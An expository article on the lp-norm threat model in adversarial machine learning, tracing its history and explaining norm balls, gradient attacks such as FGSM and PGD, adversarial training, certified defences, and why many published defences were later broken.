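# The lp-norm threat model in adversarial robustness: tractability chosen over realism

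## Adversarial examples, threat models and norm balls

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "stop sign". The usual test takes a picture that wasn't used in training and lets every pixel change by a small, bounded amount. The classifier passes if no permitted change produces a wrong label. The bound limits the distance between the original picture and the changed one, measured with one of a family of functions called lp norms. The test therefore represents an attacker who can only make small changes to a given picture.

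### How the small changes came to light

Attacks on classifiers are older than the name "adversarial example". *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the subject, traces the first papers to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed shortly by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few edits could get a spam email past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word. The spammer misspells the words that count most heavily against the message and adds words common in legitimate mail, while keeping the text readable. For some years nonlinear classifiers looked safer. Šrndić and Laskov reported in 2013 that the most aggressive evasion they could devise got only 0.025 percent of malicious PDF files past one.

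Their attack had simply been too weak. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, replaced guesswork with the gradient, which gives for each input value how fast the classifier's score rises or falls as that value changes. If $g(x)$ is the score for "malicious" and $x^0$ the attacker's original file, the attack looks for

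$$\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max},$$

where $d$ measures how much the attacker has altered. As a demonstration they altered the grey levels of a handwritten "3", up to a fixed total, until a linear classifier took it for a "7". Their real target was malware detectors that count keywords in PDF files. Removing an object from such a file tends to corrupt it, so the attack only added keywords, and five to ten additions got almost every malicious file past a linear detector. Neural networks held out longer, until the attack also steered the files towards the profile of legitimate ones.

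Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, arrived at a similar method from a different direction. They wanted to know how deep networks represent images. As Biggio and Roli tell it, they searched for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer and expected to see something happen to the object or its background. For an image $x$, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$, they solved approximately

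$$\min_r \; \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \;\; x + r \in [0,1]^m,$$

where $r$ is the change, $\|r\|_2$ its Euclidean length and $m$ the number of values in the image. The changes they found were almost invisible. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a whole series of unrelated pictures "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network. Random noise was far less harmful: on handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the images hardly readable still left half of them correctly classified, while calculated changes about a sixteenth as large left none. Many of the altered images also misled networks with a different design or different training data.

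Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" for these images, but they described no attacker and made no claim about security. They were studying how networks behave, and were surprised that a network could generalise well to new pictures yet misclassify images almost identical to ones it classified correctly. The idea of an attacker came from work on spam and malware, where changes did not need to be invisible. Later research on image classifiers combined that attacker with the invisible changes Szegedy and colleagues had studied.

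A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made the phenomenon famous with a photograph of a panda. Shifting every pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, changed the network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon", with high confidence.

### A broad definition and a narrow one

"Adversarial example" has been used in two senses ever since. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) uses the broad sense, an input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The narrow sense, which remains common, covers only small changes to inputs that the model would otherwise handle correctly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, describes an adversarial example as the result of a "small perturbation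 performed on a real natural example".

Image spam fits the broad definition but not the narrow one. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2005 spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where filters that read only text could not find it. When filter designers responded with software that extracts text from images, spammers covered the images with random noise patterns. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that spammers make these images from scratch, so there is no original from which to measure a small change.

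Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term while co-writing the paper with Szegedy and colleagues, later argued for the broad sense. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) counts an unaltered photograph of an apple in a mesh bag as an adversarial example. He had looked for a setting strange enough to defeat a classifier, and the classifier tagged the photograph only as "material". He also objects to making success part of the definition, because if an input qualifies only when the model gets it wrong, every model has a 100 percent error rate on adversarial examples and nobody can compare defences.

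Official definitions differ too. The glossary of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards institute NIST, calls an adversarial example a "modified testing sample" that induces an error. This definition requires an original sample and a successful attack, but not a small change. The EU AI Act's wording is closer to OpenAI's. Article 15, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires protection for high-risk systems, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

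The narrow definition makes closeness to an original picture part of what an attack is, so a defence against small changes looks like a defence against attackers in general. Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about such attacks is that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. Minimal changes are a good way to study how sensitive a model is, but Biggio and Roli argue that an attacker who can make larger changes would use the full amount available to cause the most confident error possible.

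### What a threat model specifies

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat it as part of the defence itself in their guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that without a threat model, the claim that a defence works is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could rewrite the model's weights.

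Security researchers call an attack untargeted if any error will do, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one. Someone trying to enter a secure building by deceiving a face-recognition system needs to be identified as a person with access, not as a random stranger. Likewise, a malware author needs malicious files to be classified as harmless, and gains nothing when harmless files are flagged as malicious.

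An attacker may know everything about a model or very little. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the model, though many versions allow queries and some reveal the model's confidence in each label. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming full knowledge, following Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its opponents know how it works. In a white-box test, the defender also commits to a model first, and the attacker then designs an attack against that model.

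An attacker's action space is the set of inputs that the attacker is allowed or able to submit. For the PDF malware above, it contained every file obtainable by adding up to a fixed number of keywords, a limit that followed from how PDF files work. Gilmer and colleagues sort action spaces into five kinds, from indistinguishable changes to no constraint. They also draw attention to the attacker's starting point. A spammer chooses what to send, but in most research on image classifiers the attacker must start from a picture drawn at random from the test data.

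### Norms, balls and budgets

To a classifier, a digital image is a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, here scaled so that 0 is darkest and 1 brightest. Subtracting the original image $x$ from the altered image $x'$ gives the change $\delta = x' - x$, also a list of 3,072 numbers. An lp norm turns that list into a single size:

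$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 2$ this is the ordinary Euclidean length, the l2 norm. As $p$ grows, the largest entry counts for more and more, and in the limit only that entry matters: the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. By convention the l0 "norm" is the number of values that have changed at all, by however much. (Strictly it is not a norm, but the name has stuck.)

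A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of a given one:

$$B_p(x, \epsilon) = \{\, x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon \,\}.$$

The radius $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers often write budgets as fractions with denominator 255. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value at once by up to eight steps in either direction.

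These sizes do not always match how a change looks. Suppose the whole 32 by 32 image is brightened by 8/255 without pushing any value above the maximum. The l-infinity size is 8/255, or about 0.031, and the l2 size is $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$. If instead a single pixel turns from black to white, its three values change by 1 each. The l2 size is then $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, nearly the same as before, but the l-infinity size is 1, the largest possible.

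| Change to a 32 by 32 colour image | l0 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten every value by 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Move every value by 8/255, some up and some down | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Turn one black pixel white | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Turn a black patch of 4 by 4 pixels white | 48 | 6.93 | 1 |

An l-infinity budget of 8/255 permits the brightening and rules out the white pixel. An l0 budget of three values does the opposite. An l2 budget of 1.74 permits both.

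Raising every value in an image by $\epsilon$ is the same size of change under every $\ell_p$ norm as raising some values by $\epsilon$ and lowering the rest by $\epsilon$, but the two can affect a classifier very differently. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why with a linear classifier, which multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. Uniform brightening shifts the total by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights, and positive and negative weights may largely cancel. An attacker who raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights avoids this cancellation and shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight. With 3,072 values and a budget of 8/255, $\epsilon n$ is about 96, so the attack moves the score as much as changing 96 values of average weight from one end of their range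 to the other. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way.

The choice of norm also determines which images count as neighbours. Goodfellow compared images of handwritten digits, which have 784 values each, and found a "4" and a "9" only 2.83 apart in l2. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 per value to a "4" left it a "4" but moved it 4.8 in l2. An l2 ball large enough to contain the noisy "4" could therefore also contain a different digit. In l-infinity, the noise measured 0.3, which is less than the 0.76 between the closest pair of different digits.

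### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

In the norm-ball threat model, the attacker receives a random test input and may move it anywhere within a norm ball of fixed radius around the original. Any wrong label usually counts as success, and in the strictest version the attack is white-box.

Two numbers then describe a classifier $f$. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it labels correctly, and robust accuracy the share that it labels correctly under every allowed change:

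$$\text{clean} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) = y\}\big], \qquad \text{robust} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta) = y\}\Big].$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the test data. The attacker is always allowed to leave the image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

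Robust accuracy can be far lower than clean accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that maxout networks, a design of the early 2010s, misclassified 0.94 percent of clean handwritten digits. The error rate rose to 89.4 percent when a one-step attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.25. Clean accuracy was therefore about 99 percent, and robust accuracy was at most 10.6 percent.

"At most" is needed because nobody can try every permitted change. With a budget of 8/255, each value in an 8-bit image has up to 17 permitted settings, so an image with 3,072 values has up to about $10^{3780}$ permitted versions. Researchers instead run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly under all of them. Stronger attacks can only lower that count.

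The formula for robust accuracy uses a distance and a budget in place of a description of an attacker. Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is "highly limited" as a description of real threats, but defend it because it is precise and because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. Gilmer and colleagues found that it lacked a strong security motivation. Goodfellow is an author of both papers, so the disagreement does not divide neatly into camps. What did researchers gain and lose by using a norm ball to represent an attacker?

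## Why norm balls are easy to work with

Norm balls gave researchers a tractable problem. A norm ball is easy to state and easy to optimise against, because a computer can search it efficiently for damaging changes. Attacks are also easy to score, because nobody has to look at the altered pictures to decide what they show. A rule can be easy to state without having the other two advantages. For example, "Alter this photograph however you like, as long as it still shows the same person" is clear, but there is no formula to optimise, and a person has to judge every attempt.

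### Stating the problem and scoring the answers

A norm, a budget and a set of labelled pictures define the whole task, so groups that use the same three can compare their results. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, much as Carlini and colleagues did, that an evaluation needs limits on the attacker, but they describe lp constraints as "tractable but incomplete". Gilmer and colleagues point out that the looser rule about photographs has no comparable formula, because there is no obvious function for determining whether a change has preserved a picture's content.

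An attack produces new pictures that nobody has labelled, so researchers need another way to decide whether the classifier's answers are correct. They assume that every picture in the ball has the same label as the original picture at its centre. Goodfellow and colleagues described this as a form of learning in which labels for new points are obtained on request. A person would normally supply those labels, but here a rule copies them from nearby points.

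For very small budgets, the assumption that the true label stays the same is hard to dispute. An 8-bit image file discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier has no good reason to change its answer over differences of that size. Larger budgets require judgement. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses budgets from earlier work that are meant to be small enough to preserve the true label. They usually preserve it, but not for every image.

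Norm balls save a great deal of human labour because nobody has to check the labels of the altered images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained their best classifier on 300 million synthetic images and attacked the images during training. A person checking one altered version of each image, at one per second, day and night, would need nine and a half years to confirm the labels. But the balls around the labelled pictures cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and Gilmer and colleagues say that the rest is difficult to evaluate automatically.

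Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the lp adversarial examples in their 2014 paper as a toy problem, according to Gilmer and colleagues, a group that includes Goodfellow. Evaluation would be easy, and they hoped that solutions would also help with other problems. On that view, a norm ball doesn't have to resemble anything an attacker does, as long as it is difficult to defend against for the same reasons as realistic attacks, so that a solution would also work against those attacks.

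### The worst change to a linear classifier

The ball helps most with optimisation, and the linear classifier shows why. Write its score as $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ lists the weights and $b$ is a constant, and let the sign of the score decide between two labels. A change $\delta$ moves the score by

$$w \cdot \delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i .$$

Under an l-infinity budget, each $\delta_i$ may lie anywhere between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, whatever the others do. The attacker can therefore deal with each value separately, and matching every change to the sign of its weight is the best possible attack. Each value then contributes $\epsilon |w_i|$, so the attack and its effect are

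$$\delta^* = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad w \cdot \delta^* = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \|w\|_1 .$$

Here $\|w\|_1$, the l1 norm of the weights, is the sum of their absolute values. To lower the score instead, the attacker reverses the sign of the change to each coordinate. The attacker can compute the best change directly from the weights, without a search. An l2 budget is almost as simple. The best change points in the direction of $w$ and raises the score by $\epsilon \|w\|_2$.

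Suppose a linear classifier for 32 by 32 colour images has 3,072 weights, each equal to 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker can change each input value by up to 8/255. The best attack moves the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the attacker instead changes every value by the full 8/255 but chooses the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift then grows with the square root of 3,072 and comes to about 0.017. The best attack can therefore change the sign of a score of 0.5, while a random change would have to be almost thirty times its typical size to do so.

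For a linear classifier, the same calculation can also prove that a prediction is robust. If an image's score is further from zero than $\epsilon \|w\|_1$, no change within the budget can alter its label. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6 percent of clean images and 99 percent once each pixel value could change by 0.25.

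### Attacking a network with gradients

A neural network is not linear, but its gradient at any given picture supplies a linear approximation that holds nearby. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that measures how badly the output of a network with weights $\theta$ fits the correct label $y$ for the picture $x$. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_x L$, can then play the part that $w$ played above. Goodfellow and colleagues called the resulting attack the fast gradient sign method:

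$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient, which the software that trains the network can already compute. Szegedy and colleagues had used a search that was too slow to repeat throughout training. The one-step method was cruder, but with a budget of 0.1 it made a convolutional network misclassify 87 percent of the test images in a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes.

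The attack's success does not prove that networks are close to linear over the whole ball. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks built from linear pieces and found that the path from a picture to its altered version crossed many pieces, and tended to cross significantly more than a path in a random direction. This contradicts the linear explanation. The gradient at the starting picture is therefore an imperfect guide to how the network behaves further out, and an attacker can do better by recomputing it along the way.

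Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the repeated version the centre of their work. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the ball around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
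4. If the result has left the ball, replace it with the nearest point inside.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the return to the ball,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Projecting a changed image back into a norm ball is simple. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball with a budget of 8, a pixel that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, so the program cuts 109 back to 108. For an $\ell_2$ ball, if the whole change is longer than $\epsilon$, the program scales it down to length $\epsilon$. Nobody has an equally simple procedure for finding the nearest picture that still shows the same person.

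A well-known weakness of gradient ascent is that it may end on a low peak when the loss has many. Mądry and colleagues investigated this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The peaks it reached were far apart but very similar in height, with no outliers. They concluded that the search was "tractable after all", at least for gradient-based methods, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

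They also acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist, and Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. A small network still classified a handwritten "8" correctly after PGD had taken 200 steps from each of ten starting points, but an exhaustive search of the same ball found an altered image that the network classified as a "2".

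### Training against the attack

A fast attack also makes a defence possible. Mądry and colleagues wrote the whole problem as a single expression:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change that most increases the current network's loss. In the outer minimum, the defender looks for weights that keep the loss low even after that change. Mądry and colleagues trace this min-max form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who began working on it in 1939.

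Adversarial training alternates between the two halves. For each batch of training pictures, the program runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights on the altered pictures, which keep their original labels. By Danskin's theorem, an update computed at the worst change reduces the worst-case loss under certain smoothness conditions. Neural networks don't quite meet those conditions, and PGD only approximates the worst change, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

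The quality of the inner attack matters a great deal. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of clean digits and digits altered by their one-step method, which cut its error rate under that method from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size still had error rates between 86 and 91 percent. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, networks trained on the one-step attack learned to handle only the narrow set of images it produces and had no resistance to PGD.

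Training on PGD did better. The table gives the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The network is the same in every row, and its apparent robustness falls as the attack improves. The defence also lowered its clean accuracy, which reached 95.2 percent for the same design with ordinary training. The defence needs a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave every picture the same label.

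The other main drawback is the extra computing. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the usual ten-step attack multiplies the computation in each round of training by nine. In 2024 they reached 74 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, using a variant of the same objective and far more data and computing power.

Adversarial training depends on all three kinds of tractability. The budget fixes the goal, the gradient supplies the altered pictures, and the inherited labels turn them into training data without human help. Researchers therefore train a network on almost exactly the quantity they later judge it by, with the same ball and often a similar attack. This raises the score efficiently but provides no independent evidence of how the network handles attacks outside the ball.

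### Proving that no attack exists

A network that survives PGD may still fail against a better attack. A certificate rules this out for a particular picture by proving that no change within a given norm ball alters the model's answer. The ball's shape makes certification easier too.

The cheapest method follows the entire ball through the network. An l-infinity ball is a box, in which every value has a lowest and a highest possible setting. Gowal and colleagues push those limits through one layer at a time. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints $\mu$ and may vary by $r$ on either side, and the layer has weights $W$ and constants $b$, then its outputs have

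$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r ,$$

where $|W|$ is the table of weights with the minus signs removed. For the first layer this is just the linear calculation again, carried out for each unit of the network. After the last layer, the method compares the lowest possible score for the correct label with the highest possible score for every other label. If the correct label still wins, no attack in the ball can succeed. The whole check costs about as much as running the network twice.

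The bounds are valid but can be very loose, because interval arithmetic doesn't track how the values depend on one another. If two units both copy an input between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the computed range is −1 to 1. These errors accumulate across layers. Gowal and colleagues included the bounds in the training loss, which trained the networks to have tight bounds. They then used an exact solver with a time limit for the final check, and certified correct answers on about 32 percent of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255.

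Networks that have not had this kind of training are harder to certify, even with more careful bounds. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) tested networks with ordinary or adversarial training on ten images of handwritten digits, and the radius its methods could certify was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest successful change PGD found. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from weak proofs and how much from weak attacks.

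### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the inside of the network altogether. Their method starts from any classifier $f$ and builds a new one, $g$, by adding random noise to the picture many times and taking the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \text{the label } c \text{ that maximises } \; P\big(f(x + z) = c\big), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

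The noise $z$ is Gaussian, which means that each value in the picture receives its own random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose that $f$ gives the most common label with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ keeps its answer under every change with an l2 length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

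The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. It turns 0.9 into about 1.28 and 0.1 into about −1.28. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The noisy copies of the original picture form a cloud around it, and an attacker who changes the picture by $\delta$ shifts the cloud by $\delta$. The proof relies on the overlap between the original and shifted clouds, because the votes can't change much if most of the noisy pictures could have come from either one. In a 32 by 32 colour image with $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise typically has a length of about 28, so a shift of 0.64 leaves the clouds largely overlapping.

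To find out how much they can change, Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier would lose votes fastest while still giving 90 percent of them to the top label at the start. With two labels, the worst case is a classifier that divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For that classifier the top label's share of the votes falls from $p_A$ to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

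where $\Phi$ turns positions back into probabilities. A change of length 0.3 lowers the share from 90 to about 75 percent, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to 50 percent, where the label is about to flip. No other classifier with the same starting votes can do worse, so the guarantee holds for all of them, however large or complicated.

Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so only the length of the change matters. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares rule out exactly an l2 ball of changes, so the result can't be improved without knowing more about $f$. The ball follows from the mathematics of the noise, not from what an attacker might want or be able to do.

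Nobody can calculate the vote shares of a real network exactly, so the method estimates them. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess the top label, then 100,000 more to find a value that $p_A$ almost certainly exceeds, and assigns all the remaining probability to the runner-up. The resulting certificate has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius can't exceed about $4\sigma$, because the lower bound on $p_A$ from a finite sample is always below 1.

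This method is useful only if the network $f$ can classify noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on them. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they certified correct answers for 49 percent of the test images they sampled at an l2 radius of 0.5, and for 12 percent at a radius of 3. An l2 change of 1 can alter a thousand pixel values by about 8/255 each. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. The classifier that reached 49 percent had a clean accuracy of 67 percent, compared with 44 percent for the one tuned to the largest radius. Each ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time. No other certified defence had been shown to work on full-size ImageNet pictures.

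### Why the exact score stays out of reach

Exact robust accuracy, the number researchers most want, is one part of the problem that is not tractable. Checking a single altered picture takes a moment, but exact robust accuracy depends on every picture in the ball. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that questions of this kind are NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, the most familiar type of unit. A fast method that settled every case would also solve a large family of famous problems that have no known fast method.

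Their argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. A ReLU computes $\max(0, z)$, so it passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. For each clause, the network uses one to compute

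$$1 - \max(0, \; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

where each $q$ is 1 if that part of the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The result is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. The output adds up the clauses, so with $n$ clauses it reaches $n$ only if some choice satisfies every one. Deciding whether any permitted input produces that output is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle, and the permitted inputs form a box, just as they do in an l-infinity ball.

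Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in this proof, partly in its treatment of inputs between 0 and 1. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Fixing which ReLUs pass their input on and which give 0 leaves a linear problem that computers solve quickly, but $k$ ReLUs allow up to $2^k$ combinations. For networks with no nonlinear units, *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves that l1 and l-infinity robustness can be checked in polynomial time.

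Even a rough answer is hard to compute. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the smallest l1 change that fools a network with $n$ units.

Hardness in the worst case does not make every network impossible to check. Katz and colleagues proved useful properties of real collision-avoidance networks for drones, each with 300 ReLUs. But Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not got beyond about 100,000 units, and that networks of that size had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn. For larger classifiers, researchers can only close in on the true figure from both sides:

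$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certificates give only a lower bound, because a failed proof doesn't mean that an attack exists. With randomized smoothing, the lower bound also has a small chance of being wrong. Croce and colleagues rank classifiers by attacks alone, since certificates often fall far below the true robust accuracy when a network was not trained for them. Such a ranking can overrate a defence until someone finds a stronger attack. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had counted 18 defences that turned out weaker than first reported.

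## How the norm ball became the standard benchmark

Researchers settled on the norm ball by reusing it, well before anyone ran an official ranking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers stated their claims in terms of a norm ball. Six used an l-infinity budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and six used CIFAR-10. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen newer defences to show how varied the ideas had become, but all thirteen still claimed robustness to changes of bounded lp size.

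Researchers using the norm-ball definition knew that it left things out. In slides for a 2018 talk, Athalye and colleagues compared two definitions of "adversarial example". They labeled the broad one, any input crafted to fool a network, "Correct definition" but "Hard to formalize", and the norm-ball version "Not complete" but "Easy to formalize".

Athalye and colleagues used the norm-ball version in their own paper because they wanted to test other researchers' claims. A defended model is often easy to fool with a change slightly over the budget, but its developers can reply that they never claimed it would resist changes that large. Athalye and colleagues therefore stayed within each paper's budget, so a successful attack showed that the published claim was wrong.

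### A run of failed defences

Shared rules let one group check another group's claims, and many defences failed. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten of the detection methods they examined, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). A detector tries to recognise and reject altered pictures, so an attacker who knows about it looks for a picture that gets past both the detector and the classifier. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences, breaking six completely and a seventh in part. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen of the defences they examined. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work had shown to be ineffective.

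The seven defences failed in 2018 for the same reason. The standard attacks follow the gradient, and each defence made the gradient useless without making the classifier much harder to fool. Athalye and colleagues called this effect obfuscated gradients.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 17 before passing the image to the network, which leaves 16 brightness levels. A value of 100 becomes 102, and so do 99 and 101. Tiny changes have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. The classifier falsely appears robust. An attacker with a budget of 8 can lower the value from 100 to 93, which rounds to 85. The network's input then drops by 17, more than twice the change the attacker made.

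To attack a defence like this, Athalye and colleagues run the picture through the rounding step as usual but skip that step when they compute the gradient. If $g$ is the rounding step and $f$ the network behind it, $g(x)$ is always close to $x$, so they use

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z = g(x)} .$$

This gradient is only roughly right, but over many steps it still leads to adversarial examples. They named the method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation.

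Some defences alter the picture at random before classifying it, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. A few defences run an optimisation loop that cleans up each picture before the network classifies it. The loop in effect makes the network extremely deep, so gradients vanish or explode as they pass back through it. The attacker can avoid the loop by searching only among pictures that the loop would leave unchanged.

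These methods reduced four of the seven defences to 0 percent accuracy and two more to 5 and 9 percent, while the seventh kept 55 percent. These figures exclude the adversarial training that some of the papers had combined with their own defence. Adversarial training held up much better. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47 percent at a budget of 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing to contradict the claims made for it.

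They also listed five symptoms of an attack that isn't working properly, most of which follow from simple logic. An attacker who has the model's weights can do everything an attacker without them can, so a black-box attack should never beat a white-box one. An attacker with no budget limit can replace the picture with a different one, so the attack should always succeed. A larger budget should never make an attack less successful, and random guessing inside the ball should not find adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. A one-step attack should not beat one that takes many steps.

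The list of five symptoms was useful, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that researchers had started to treat the absence of those symptoms as proof that a defence was sound. Their paper, *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, covers defences that inject random noise into the network. A defence can hide its gradients without showing any of the five symptoms, and Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might miss some cases.

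By 2020 evaluations had improved much. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that the share of new defences whose authors had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018, and then to nearly all. They still broke the thirteen defences without new techniques. Many of the original authors had reused an adaptive attack built for another defence. Others had maximised a loss that was "not actually a good proxy for attack success", so even a perfect search can end on an image that the model still classifies correctly.

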